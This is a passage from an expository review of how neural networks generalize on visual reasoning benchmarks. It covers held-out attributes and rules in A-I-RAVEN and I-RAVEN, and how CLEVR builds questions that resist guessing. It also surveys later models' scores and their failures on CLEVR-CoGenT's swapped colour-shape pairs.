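I-RAVEN's way of making answer panels gives a useful baseline here. Suppose the program changes type 3 to 7, size 1 to 2 and colour 3 to 5, and offers all eight combinations of old and new values. A solver that handles type and size but not colour can narrow these down to (3, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 5), and will guess right half the time. In layouts with more attributes, the answers may not differ in colour at all, and then the same solver is always right. A solver that ignores the held-out attribute and handles everything else perfectly should therefore score at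 least 50%, or at least 25% if two attributes are held out. These baselines are more informative than the 12.5% chance level, because a network can score well above chance without having extended any rule to the held-out attribute.

### Thirteen networks on A-I-RAVEN

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained thirteen networks with the same general settings. Most compare panels as learned lists of numbers. PrAE and ALANS use explicit symbolic reasoning, STSN first separates each panel into objects, and CNN-LSTM is a simple baseline. The table gives test accuracy in percent and, for comparison, the I-RAVEN scores that the networks' designers published.

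| Network | I-RAVEN, published | I-RAVEN, same settings | A/Color | A/Position | A/Size | A/Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 97.6 | 90.9 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 54.3 | 44.3 |
| RelBase | 91.1 | 89.6 | 67.4 | 76.6 | 51.1 | 44.1 |
| PredRNet | 96.5 | 88.8 | 59.4 | 73.7 | 47.5 | 40.2 |
| MRNet | 83.5 | 86.7 | 33.6 | 62.6 | 20.6 | 19.4 |
| SCL | 95.0 | 83.4 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 65.6 | 49.5 |
| CPCNet | 98.5 | 70.4 | 51.2 | 68.3 | 43.5 | 38.6 |
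| STSN | 95.7 | 59.0 | 39.3 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 39.1 |
| SRAN | 60.8 | 58.2 | 38.3 | 56.9 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| CoPINet | 46.1 | 43.2 | 32.5 | 41.3 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| CNN-LSTM | 18.9 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| ALANS | none | 27.0 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| PrAE | 77.0 | 19.5 | 47.9 | 68.2 | 41.3 | 37.0 |
| WReN | 23.8 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |

DRNet, the best network on I-RAVEN in these runs, fell from 90.9% to 70.0% when colour was the held-out attribute, to 54.3% when it was size, and to 44.3% when it was type (A/Type). It still scored 93.9% on the A/Type validation puzzles, so it had learned to solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on. With two held-out attributes, the best scores of any network were 40.8% for colour and size, 33.5% for size and type, and 32.0% for colour and type.

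The position scores are inflated because position can vary only in the three layouts that contain a grid of objects, so the other four layouts test nothing unfamiliar. DRNet scores between 97% and 99% on those four, but about 41% on puzzles with a two-by-two or three-by-three grid.

Several networks scored much lower on plain I-RAVEN in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's tests than their designers had reported, including CPCNet (70.4%, down from 98.5%), STSN (59.0%, down from 95.7%) and PrAE (19.5%, down from 77.0%). Małkiński and Mańdziuk did not tune the settings for each network or add altered copies of the training puzzles, as designers often do. PrAE scored far higher on A/Color than on I-RAVEN, which makes sense only if its training on I-RAVEN went wrong. STSN's scores over three runs had a standard deviation of 18.5 points. A low score in the table may therefore reflect poor training rather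 than poor generalization, so the gap between validation and test scores is the safer comparison.

Some of the A/Color results are encouraging. In the single-object layout, the answers can differ only in type, size and colour, so a solver that ignored colour could expect to score at most 50%. SCL scored 71.3%, so it must have got colour right without guessing on roughly 40% of the puzzles, even though colour had never changed along a row in training. It may have extended the rules, or used a cruder method such as preferring a colour that already appears in the grid. That method would often work for Distribute Three, because the missing colour is already present in both rows above.

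On type, by contrast, DRNet and RelBase did slightly worse than a solver that ignored type but was otherwise perfect, and MRNet did far worse, scoring 19.4% after 93.0% on validation. MRNet may have kept applying the Constant rule and picked shapes that matched their neighbours. Alternatively, the unfamiliar changes of shape may have disrupted its handling of size and colour as well. A test with answer choices that differ only in size and colour would distinguish these explanations.

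PoNG later outperformed all thirteen networks in the primary regimes, scoring 80.3% on A/Color, 79.3% on A/Position, 73.5% on A/Size and 59.4% on A/Type. With two attributes held out, it scored 44.7% for colour and size, but only 34.3% for colour and type and 32.1% for size and type, about the same as the earlier networks.

### New layouts

A split can also keep the rules and change the arrangement of the objects. In *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN* (2020), Spratley, Ehinger and Miller trained networks on one of RAVEN's layouts and tested them on another. They had also found the flaw in RAVEN's answers and realised that it could spoil this kind of test. A network that learns to pick the answer with the most common features in one layout can use the same shortcut to pass the test on any other. They therefore had their networks score each candidate separately.

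They compared a ResNet with two networks of their own. Rel-Base (RelBase in the table above) encodes each panel and then looks for patterns across the panels. Rel-AIR first splits each panel into objects and records each object's position and size, then compares them.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet | Rel-Base | Rel-AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right objects | same layout | 27.8% | 90.1% | 98.1% |
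| Left and right objects | upper and lower objects | 3.7% | 32.7% | 66.8% |
| Upper and lower objects | left and right objects | 3.0% | 22.6% | 60.8% |
| Two-by-two grid | same layout | 26.3% | 60.2% | 88.2% |
| Two-by-two grid | three-by-three grid | 14.0% | 41.6% | 67.0% |
| Three-by-three grid | two-by-two grid | 14.4% | 34.0% | 61.9% |

Separating the objects helps. Rel-Base loses about 57 points when the objects move from side by side to one above the other, while Rel-AIR loses about 31. But Rel-AIR had some help, because Spratley and colleagues had already trained its object-finding stage on every layout. For all three networks, they also used validation puzzles from the new layout to decide when to stop training. They defend training the object-finding stage this way by saying that the reasoning stages were never trained on the new layout, which is reasonable if the question is about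 reasoning alone.

The ResNet's scores of 3% and 3.7% are far below chance, apparently because of how the images were drawn. The experimenters had inverted them to show white shapes on black. Since the objects in the two layouts hardly overlap, the network received signals in places that had always been black in training. Without the inversion, its average score on new layouts rose to 13.65%, just above chance. A network can therefore fail a generalization test for reasons unrelated to the rules.

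### Removing a rule altogether

In A-I-RAVEN's primary regimes, the training puzzles still include every rule, applied to other attributes. But in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) removed rules from I-RAVEN's training puzzles entirely. In one version, no attribute in any training puzzle followed Progression, and in another, none followed Progression or Arithmetic. Li then tested each network on both the rules it had trained on and the omitted ones.

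CoPINet and another contrast-based network, DCNet, took the pictures as input. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, received each puzzle as a sequence of numbers for attributes such as type, size and colour, and produced the missing panel in the same form.

| Network | Progression omitted: familiar rules | Progression omitted: missing rule | Both omitted: familiar rules | Both omitted: missing rules |
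|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on numbers | 92.62% | 47.00% | 93.42% | 31.47% |
| CoPINet | 58.45% | 30.29% | 72.75% | 16.13% |
| DCNet | 56.91% | 36.43% | 77.43% | 23.93% |

The transformer's results are the most revealing because it received the attributes directly, which rules out errors of perception. It lost about half its accuracy when Progression was held back and two thirds when both rules were. In the single-object layout, it predicted 96.88% of the numbers correctly but chose the right answer only 45.31% of the time. Li explains that the candidates often differ in one or two numbers, so a nearly correct prediction can still lead to the wrong panel.

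Li concludes that such networks often rely on memorisation and local pattern matching instead of true analogical reasoning. The drop shows that they had not learned a general method for finding rules. But it does not establish that they relied on memorisation, because they solved new puzzles with familiar rules, and the transformer solved nearly all of them.

### Does failing on a held-out rule reveal a shortcut?

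Suppose a network has trained on 42,000 puzzles in which colour never changes along a row. "Colour stays the same" and "colour can follow any rule that size can follow" both fit every puzzle, but nothing in the training puzzles favours the second, broader reading. If the network learns the narrower reading and fails at test, it may have lacked evidence that colour could vary by rule.

In A/Color's training puzzles, constant colour is the intended rule, and the network has learned it correctly but too narrowly. In RAVEN's original answers, by contrast, the cue in the distractors was never part of the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut covers both cases, since "colour stays the same" also works in training and fails when the regularity disappears. But only the RAVEN failure shows that the network had earlier succeeded without using the intended rule.

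A-I-RAVEN's last three regimes test whether colour becomes easier when it varies by one rule in training. The best score among the thirteen networks is 70.0% when colour stays constant in training, 75.6% when it follows Progression, 66.7% with Arithmetic and 65.7% with Distribute Three. Varying colour in training therefore barely helps, even though the test puzzles in these regimes include constant colours, which should be easy. One defence of the networks is that "colour always rises or falls" fits the Progression training set as well as "colour stays the same" fits the constant one. To learn that rules are interchangeable, a network may need to train on puzzles in which several rules govern several attributes, and to have some built-in tendency to treat attributes alike.

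Once a network has that tendency, a few examples can help it a lot. Małkiński and Mańdziuk also made I-RAVEN-Mesh, which draws a pattern of one to twelve lines over each I-RAVEN puzzle. The number or position of the lines follows its own rule, and at least one distractor differs from the answer only in its lines. DRNet trained first on I-RAVEN and then on 1/64 of the new training set, about 650 puzzles, and scored 50.6 points higher than when it trained on those puzzles alone. SCL gained 34.8 points, but five of the nine networks gained less than 15. DRNet and SCL had evidently learned something reusable from I-RAVEN, even though both do badly when they get no examples of a rule applied to a held-out attribute.

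The main reply to the missing-evidence argument is that people don't need such examples. Barrett and colleagues are almost certain that a person who had learned to use XOR on line colours could use it on shape colours too. If the test is meant to measure the ability to transfer a rule in this way, a network that needs separate training for each attribute lacks that ability, whatever the reason.

Barrett and colleagues note, though, that a person who had mastered XOR for colours might well be unsure what it means for sizes. They also declined to give a human score for PGM, because people take the test without practice, while the networks train on over a million puzzles. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, but newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

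Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, made a more direct comparison using a simplified task, in which the solver saw one example row and had to say which of two other rows followed the same rule. They used 40 rules, each a relation applied to one attribute, and trained networks on 35 of them. This design avoids a weakness they see in PGM's held-out triples regime, where a test puzzle can contain familiar rules alongside the new one, and a network can rely on those instead.

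Twenty-five people, recruited online and given no training on the rules, answered 60 questions each. They were wrong 27.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SCL, which was trained without those rules, was wrong 26.8% of the time on the same questions. It also tended to make more errors on the rules that people found hard. Across 13 pairs of rules, its errors had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's errors and 0.90 with the time people took to answer.

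So transfer takes people some effort, and at least one network can match them on a simple enough task. This doesn't show that SCL matches people in general, because it had trained on 400,000 rows of the same kind of picture, with only two answers to choose from, and ordinary paid volunteers may not have tried very hard. People also had relevant experience from outside the test, since anyone who has watched a sky darken knows that shades can change gradually. Comparing them with a network that has only ever seen constant colours shows that the network's experience was too narrow or its learning too rigid, but not which.

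A failure on a held-out split is therefore good evidence that a network can't yet extend what it learned in that particular training, but weak evidence that it relied on a spurious cue.

### Building in objects and rules

If networks learn rules too narrowly because they mix all the attributes of a panel, one remedy is to separate perception from reasoning. Object-centric networks do this with a fixed number of slots, each a short list of numbers. The slots compete for parts of the picture until each describes roughly one object. A second stage then compares the objects. In many designs, this stage receives only the relations between objects, such as how similar two of them are, and not their descriptions. A rule learned this way can't depend on what the objects look like, so it should carry over to new ones.

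*Slot Abstractors* (2024) presents a network that compares objects by their relations. On PGM, it has the best scores among the seven later networks on interpolation (91.6%) and extrapolation (39.3%), the regimes with unfamiliar shades and sizes. These figures come from a single training run per regime. It scored only 20.4% on held-out triples and 14.3% on shape colour. Comparing objects by their relations seems to help a network cope with new values of an attribute, but much less with a rule that was never applied to that attribute in training.

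Neuro-symbolic models make the separation stricter. PrAE's neural part estimates the probability of each attribute value in each panel. Its symbolic part then works out which rules fit these probabilities and what the missing panel should contain. NVSA represents symbols as long vectors for the reasoning step, so it takes less computation to run. ALANS uses algebra to derive its rules from each puzzle.

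A symbolic Progression rule works on any ordered list of values, such as sizes or shades, so a held-out attribute should cause less trouble. PrAE's results partly support this. On A/Type, it kept 61% of its validation score at test (37.0%, down from 61.1%), while DRNet kept 47%. When colour followed Progression in training and other rules at test, PrAE lost less than 3 points and DRNet lost 23. But PrAE had much lower validation scores, and DRNet still scored higher at test in both cases. ALANS did little better than chance in most regimes, but it also did poorly on plain I-RAVEN, so the problem may be its training.

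Eren and colleagues object that the designers of such systems usually declare the symbols in advance instead of letting the system discover them. Some systems come with a list of attributes, some with a list of rules, and PrAE also needs labels for the correct rules during training. If a system's symbolic part already contains Progression and can apply it to colour, leaving colour progressions out of the training puzzles withholds very little. The system's success on the held-out split then comes partly from the designers' knowledge of how the puzzles work.

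The ordinary networks also get some of this help, since Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained all thirteen to name the rules in each puzzle as an extra task, much as Barrett and colleagues did with WReN. When they removed the rule-naming tasks from PoNG, its score fell by 8.2 points on A/Color and 10.3 on A/Type. Still, telling a network which rules a training puzzle uses gives away less than supplying a procedure that can apply them to any attribute.

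Eren and colleagues designed their model, SLOT-DWN, to learn its symbols from the answers alone. It turns each slot into a string of bits and compares two objects bit by bit, using small learned look-up tables. It uses the same tables for every pair of objects, so it learns how two objects differ rather than what they are. In a set of simple tasks with 100 possible objects, it trained on five and was tested on the other 95. It was 98.6% accurate at judging whether two objects were the same, against 88.0% for OCRA, an earlier slot-based model, and 66.6% for a ResNet. On a task that required completing a set of three objects, it scored 84.4%, slightly behind OCRA's 86.4%. SLOT-DWN's score on that task fell to 60.8% without the separation into objects.

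SLOT-DWN did less well on matrix puzzles. With three rules per puzzle and shapes it had never seen, it scored 70.4%, against 76.9% for OCRA and 78.3% for the Slot Abstractors network, although its reasoning stage needs roughly 400 times less computation than that of Slot Abstractors. Only the shapes were new, and the model had seen all the rules and attributes in training. Eren and colleagues did not test it on PGM or A-I-RAVEN, where it would have to apply a rule to an attribute that had never followed that rule in training.

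## How CLEVR builds questions that resist guessing

RAVEN's answer panels revealed which one was correct, and the wording of a question about a picture can be just as revealing. This was a serious problem in VQA (Visual Question Answering), an early collection of 614,000 questions that people wrote about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" is correct 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, and few people ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one. A network that received only the questions scored 48.2%, while the best network that also received the photographs scored 60.4%.

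Goyal and colleagues made VQA harder to guess by pairing photographs. For each question, paid workers looked for a similar photograph in which the same question had a different answer. A network given only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. On the paired data, the question-only network's accuracy fell to 41.4%, and that of the best network with pictures fell to 54.2%. After retraining on the paired data, the question-only network scored 43.0%. Pairing doesn't eliminate guessing, because a guesser can still be right about one photograph in each pair.

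To prevent guessing, a designer has to balance the answers separately for each kind of question. If "yes" and "no" were equally common only across the whole dataset, questions beginning "Is there a clock" would still have the answer "yes" 98% of the time. Balancing each kind of question is hard to do with photographs, but Johnson and colleagues could do it in CLEVR because a computer program generated both the pictures and the questions.

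### From template to answer

The program places three to ten objects at random on the floor and gives each a random shape, size, material and colour. It leaves small gaps between them, keeps each at least partly visible, and varies the lights and camera slightly. Knowing what a banana looks like may help with VQA, but general knowledge doesn't help with these scenes because any object can be any of the eight colours.

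The questions come from 90 families. Each family has one template for a functional program and about four templates for the English wording. The template behind the example question from the first section might look like this, with the slots in italics:

How many *material* things are to the *direction* of the *size* *colour* *material* *shape*?

The generator fills the slots with "rubber", "left", "large", "metal" and "sphere", leaving the colour slot between "large" and "metal" empty. It removes the operation for that slot and runs the remaining operations on its list of the objects in the scene, given here from left to right.

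| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | small red rubber cube, large blue metal cylinder, small green rubber sphere, large brown metal sphere, small purple rubber cylinder |
| filter size: large | blue cylinder, brown sphere |
| filter material: metal | blue cylinder, brown sphere |
| filter shape: sphere | brown sphere |
| unique | brown sphere, now treated as a single object |
| relate: left | red cube, blue cylinder, green sphere |
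| filter material: rubber | red cube, green sphere |
| count | 2 |

The "unique" step checks that exactly one object fits the description. If the scene had two large metal spheres, "the big metal sphere" would be ambiguous, and the generator would reject the question as ill-posed.

### Degenerate questions

The generator also has to reject questions that are ill-posed or too easy. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" If several cubes stand to the right of the sphere, the question is ill-posed. If the scene has only one cube, the question is degenerate, because the answer doesn't depend on the sphere.

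A solver can answer a degenerate question with a shortcut. If a scene has only one cube, a solver asked for the colour of the cube to the right of the sphere can name that cube's colour without knowing where the sphere is or what "to the right of" means. If there were also a cube of another colour on the sphere's left, the solver would have to understand the whole question to know which cube to choose. If most training questions were degenerate, a network could do well without learning spatial relations, just as CoPINet could do well on RAVEN without learning its rules.

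Some templates have as many as 19 slots, and most ways of filling them produce an ill-posed or degenerate question. The generator therefore fills the slots one at a time and discards a partly filled question as soon as the scene rules it out. If the scene has no spheres, for instance, the generator discards "What color is the … to the left of the sphere?" without filling the remaining slot.

Finally, the generator evens out the answers within each question family by producing candidate questions and discarding some of those whose answers are too common (rejection sampling). Questions in a family share their wording, so the wording should no longer make one answer more likely than another.

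### Answering without the picture

Johnson and colleagues ran a partial-input test from the start, using two baselines that are not given the picture. One gives the most common answer to each type of question, and the other is a network that processes the question word by word. They also tested a network with stacked attention, which uses the question to select which parts of the picture to focus on. For the human scores, they took the majority vote of three paid workers on each of 5,500 questions. The results below, in percent, come from Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), who reran the baselines for *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*.

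| What the question asks | Most common answer | Question only | Stacked attention | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 50.1 | 49.9 | 90.1 | 97.0 |
| Colour | 13.4 | 12.2 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| Material | 50.8 | 50.8 | 89.8 | 94.0 |
| Shape | 33.5 | 33.2 | 87.6 | 94.0 |
| Whether two objects share an attribute | 50–53 | 50–53 | 50–56 | 94–98 |
| Whether an object exists | 50.2 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 96.6 |
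| How many there are | 34.6 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 86.7 |
| Whether two numbers are equal | 51.4 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| Whether there are fewer | 51.6 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 87.0 |
| Whether there are more | 50.5 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 91.0 |
| All questions | 42.1 | 47.0 | 69.8 | 92.6 |

On the four attributes, both baselines score almost exactly at chance. The question-only network also gains nothing on questions about whether two objects match.

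It does better than chance on the other types, probably because longer descriptions fit fewer objects. A scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a cube, so "no" is a good guess when the description is long. Likewise, if a question asks whether there are fewer large red cubes than blue things, the longer description probably fits the smaller group. Balancing the answers within a family doesn't prevent this, because the generator can leave slots empty, so the same family produces both short and long descriptions. Counting questions are also hard to balance. Their answers range from zero to ten, but many scenes have only a few objects, so the generator can't make all the numbers equally common.

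These cues matter when interpreting the other scores. On "fewer" questions, stacked attention scored 74.9%, well above 50% but only 1.7 points above the question-only network's 73.2%. On "more" and "equal" questions, it did worse than the question-only network.

### Using only part of the question

A model that uses the picture may still be able to answer without the whole question. Johnson and colleagues measured this by cutting operations from the beginning of a question's program and checking whether the answer changed. The shortest program that still gives the right answer is the effective question.

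The program for the question about rubber things to the left of the big metal sphere has eight operations. Without the operations that identify the sphere, it has four and counts the rubber things to the left of at least one other object. The answer is still two, because the red cube and the green sphere qualify but the purple cylinder has nothing to its right. Removing "left" as well would change the answer to three, the total number of rubber things, so the effective question has four operations.

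A question can have a short effective version without being degenerate. In another of the paper's examples, a scene contains two brown cubes and a grey cylinder, and the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" A solver needs the cylinder to identify the right cube, but because both cubes are brown, it would still answer correctly if it picked the wrong one.

On questions about attributes, the accuracy of the networks in the original study fell as the effective question got longer, but not as the full program did. The networks may have skipped the unnecessary steps, but attempting every step and making mistakes would produce the same pattern, because a mistake in a step that doesn't affect the answer does no harm. Either way, the result shows that a long question is not necessarily a demanding test of reasoning.

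The evidence on spatial relations is stronger. One question asks about a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere, but only one purple cube is in the front half of the picture, so a solver can find it while ignoring the sphere. To identify such questions, Johnson and colleagues changed what the relations mean in the programs, so that "left" returned everything in the left half of the picture, regardless of the reference object. If a program still gave the right answer, position in the picture was enough to answer the question.

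They then excluded these questions and looked at the scores on the rest. Stacked attention did significantly worse on attribute questions. On counting, no network beat the question-only network, and on existence questions, none beat the baseline that gives the most common answer. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned what the spatial relations mean and were relying on absolute position instead. This seems right for counting and existence, since the pictures didn't measurably help once position alone wasn't enough. The check for degenerate questions had missed this shortcut because it detects unnecessary references, and these questions would be ambiguous without theirs.

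Accuracy also depended on the structure of the question. In a chain, each step follows from the one before, as in "the cube left of the sphere behind the cylinder". In a tree, the solver has to follow two branches and combine them, as in "the thing that is left of the sphere and behind the cylinder". On attribute questions with two spatial relations, stacked attention scored 92% on chains and 74% on trees. It scored 93% on questions with one spatial relation, but 78% on those that asked for an object matching another in some attribute. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the networks lacked a short-term memory to hold one result while working out another.

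### How later models passed 95%

Part of the problem was how the networks had been trained. In *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017), Santoro, Raposo and colleagues retrained the stacked-attention network with better settings and also trained its image-processing stage. Its score on comparing attributes rose from 52.3% to 75.4%. The original failure was therefore weaker evidence of the design's limits than it first appeared.

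Their own design, the Relation Network, did much better. It divides the picture into a grid and describes each cell as a list of numbers. Write o₁, o₂ and so on for the cells and *q* for the question. The network computes

answer = *f* ( Σ *g*(oᵢ, oⱼ, *q*) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of cells. The small network *g* looks for a relation between two cells that is relevant to the question, and *f* turns the total into an answer. Because *g* is the same for every pair, the network doesn't have to learn "left of" separately for each place in the picture.

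Other models reached similar scores in very different ways:

- IEP, from Johnson and colleagues' 2017 paper, translates the question into a program and then assembles a network from smaller ones, with one for each operation. Its best version trained on all 700,000 correct programs.
- FiLM, by Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), has no built-in steps or comparisons. The image network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the picture some pattern occurs. The question determines two numbers, γ and β, for each map *F*, and the network replaces *F* with γ*F* + β. It can amplify a map that responds to red things, for example, or turn it off by setting both numbers to zero.
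- MAC, by Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, works through a chain of identical reasoning steps, each with access to a memory of earlier ones. It does well even with a tenth of the training data.
- NS-VQA, by Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, is a neuro-symbolic model. One network lists the objects in the picture, another translates the question into a program, and ordinary computer code runs the program on the list.

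| Model | Correct programs used in training | Counting | Comparing attributes | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | none | 90.1% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| IEP | 700,000 | 92.7% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| FiLM | none | 94.3% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| MAC | none | 97.1% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA | 270 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| People | | 86.7% | 96.0% | 92.6% |

A network that ignored the picture could not come close to these scores. Simple memorisation cannot explain them either, since only about 12% of the test questions also appear in the training set. In under two years, models went from near chance to near perfect at comparing attributes, one of the main weaknesses CLEVR had exposed.

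### What the high scores left open

Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR is "not an end goal in itself", because a system hand-built around the rules of CLEVR's world might do well on it and be useless elsewhere. NS-VQA is close to such a system. Yi and colleagues wrote its reasoning steps as Python functions, one for each of CLEVR's operations. It follows the intended program rather than taking a shortcut, but its 99.8% accuracy mainly shows that its networks can read simple pictures and translate CLEVR's questions into programs.

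The correct answer doesn't always come from the correct program, either. When IEP trained with only 9,000 correct programs, it answered 88.6% of the questions correctly but, according to Yi and colleagues, recovered only half of the programs. They found that it tended to produce long, wrong programs that happened to give the right answer. Some of these may not be wrong, because two different programs can mean the same thing, and Johnson and colleagues counted only exact matches in measuring program accuracy. When trained with about 20,000 programs, IEP recovered nearly all programs correctly. Still, the effective-question analysis explains why a wrong program can so often succeed on CLEVR, and one can't tell from the score alone when this happens.

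FiLM's mistakes raise a similar doubt. For one scene, it correctly answered that there was one grey object, that there were two cyan ones, and that there were fewer grey objects than cyan. But it also answered that there were as many grey objects as cyan. Perez and colleagues call this a mistake a human wouldn't make. It suggests that FiLM had learned to answer "how many" and "as many as" as separate kinds of question, without using the counts from one to answer the other. One example can't show how common this was. FiLM had also learned something about number, since 96.1% of its counting errors were off by only one.

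Perez and colleagues also trained a version of FiLM that could not pass information from one part of the picture to another and received no coordinates. It still scored 95.3%. They infer that FiLM can reason about space using the information at a single location, because the pretrained image network has already put some information about the surroundings there. This explanation is plausible, but the result also means that a model can score 95% on CLEVR without explicitly comparing objects in different places the way the Relation Network does.

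Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, tested whether a model would still answer correctly after changes to the scene that shouldn't matter. They trained a second network, the adversary, to move the objects so that the model would change its answer. After each move, they ran the question's functional program again and rejected the new scene if the true answer had changed. They also kept the objects within the area that CLEVR normally uses, so the adversary couldn't succeed by making the objects tiny.

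When the adversary trained on sets of ten questions, FiLM's average accuracy fell from 96.2% to 83.9%. MDETR, a later model that scores 99.7% on CLEVR, averaged 93.7%, and on its worst set its accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. With sets of 1,000 questions, where one adversary had to handle many scenes, FiLM scored 93.8% and MDETR 98.5%.

The failures that Mouselinos and colleagues found show that the models' answers can depend on irrelevant details of a scene, but they don't identify a regularity in CLEVR that the models were relying on. Any model that is right 97% of the time will fail on some arrangements of objects, and an adversary that trains on ten questions has many chances to find them. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support the researchers' claim that their results cast doubt on whether models that learn only from data can reason without exploiting biases.

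High accuracy also depended on the kind of question. After training only on short questions, IEP scored 95.9% on short ones but 55.3% on long ones, because it tended to write programs that were too short. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR scenes, IEP scored 54.0% and FiLM scored 56.6%. Many of those questions used new words or concepts, such as reflections, so failing them isn't a sign of a shortcut. FiLM's score rose to 75.9% after further training on about 18,000 human-written questions. In Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues' *CLOSURE* (2019), most models lost accuracy on new combinations of phrases they already knew, so unfamiliar words can't explain those failures.

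The mix of training questions also mattered. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, trained FiLM to judge whether statements about flat coloured shapes were true. It scored 99.6% on statements about numbers, but when trained only on relational statements, such as "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape", it scored 50.6%, which is chance. It reached about 95% on relational statements if it first trained on scenes with two objects. Mixing simple and difficult examples also worked, but FiLM stayed at chance when the simple ones made up 45% or 60% of the mixture.

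FiLM could therefore learn relations, but it needed easier examples to get started. CLEVR probably provides these by mixing simple questions with hard ones. Kuhnle and colleagues changed the pictures and the image network as well as the questions, so the comparison with CLEVR isn't exact. But their result makes it risky to treat FiLM's 97.7% on CLEVR as a measure of how well it learns spatial relations in general.

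## Recombining known parts in questions about scenes

A network that scores 98% on CLEVR has trained on every shape in every colour, and on every kind of phrase the test uses. Two harder tests use combinations missing from training. CLEVR-CoGenT, introduced with CLEVR by Johnson and colleagues, leaves certain pairs of colour and shape out of the training pictures. CLOSURE, by Bahdanau and colleagues, uses unchanged pictures but combines familiar phrases in new ways.

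### Colour as a clue to shape

CoGenT, short for Compositional Generalization Test, has two conditions:

| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan | all eight colours |
| Condition B | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow | all eight colours |

Researchers train a network on condition A and test it on both conditions. A network that recognises colour and shape separately should do equally well on each, since its training data included many cubes and many red objects.

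In condition A, however, colour is a confounder for shape. A blue object may be a cube or a sphere but is never a cylinder. Once a network can pick out the spheres, it can tell the other two shapes apart by colour alone. Inferring colour from shape is less useful, because knowing an object is a cube only narrows its colour from eight possibilities to four.

In the original tests, the network with stacked attention named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in condition A and 51% in condition B. It did about equally well on spheres in both conditions. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned strong biases about the colours of objects.

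Some of those errors may have come from looking at the wrong object, for instance after mistaking a red cube for a cylinder. Such mistakes lower accuracy less on material questions, because there are only two materials and the wrong object will often have the right one. Even if these mistakes explained the whole nine-point loss on material, they would account for only roughly 16 of the 34 points lost on colour, so the network probably misread colours as well.

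*Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) introduced TbD-net, a neural module network that, like IEP, assembles itself from a small network for each operation in the question. Most of its modules output a map of the picture that highlights the objects found so far, so researchers can check each step and see more directly what went wrong. After training on condition A, TbD-net identified shapes correctly 90% of the time for the familiar pairs of colour and shape, but only 22% of the time for the swapped pairs. For colours, the figures were 91% and 84%. In one scene, it found all the brown objects, but when it had to find cubes, it missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder.

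TbD-net had therefore learned to infer shape from colour but had barely learned the reverse, which makes sense because colour reveals much more than shape does. The stacked-attention network's poor colour answers suggest that other designs can learn to infer colour from shape.

*Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (2018) traces the failure to perception. It presents XNM, a module network that reasons over a list of objects and their relations. With the correct program and the true list, XNM scored 100% on both A and B. With the correct program but objects it had to detect in the picture, it scored 98.3% on A and 72.2% on B. The perfect score isn't surprising, since the true list gives colour and shape as separate labels, but the comparison shows that the reasoning steps did not cause the drop. Explicit reasoning therefore doesn't prevent this failure. NS-VQA, which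 runs ordinary code on the objects it detects, fell from 99.8% on A to 63.9% on B, and such code can't correct the error when the vision stage records a cube as a cylinder.

A small part of the drop is unrelated to vision. The accuracy of a network that received only the questions fell from 55.2% on condition A to 50.9% on condition B. A question about the colour of a cube has four possible answers in condition A, and all four are wrong in condition B.

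### Fine-tuning on the swapped colours

In their 2017 paper, Johnson and colleagues trained their networks further on condition B, using 3,000 pictures and 30,000 questions, and then retested them on both conditions. Mascharka and colleagues did the same with TbD-net.

| Network | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.2% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 54.9% |
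| Stacked attention | 80.3% | 68.7% | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| IEP | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| TbD-net | 98.8% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

IEP gained 19 points on B and lost more than 20 on A. Colour predicts shape as well in condition B as in condition A, but with the pairings reversed, so a network can adapt by reversing its shortcut instead of giving it up. IEP's scores look very much like the result of such a reversal. Johnson and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on both conditions together would reduce the drop on A.

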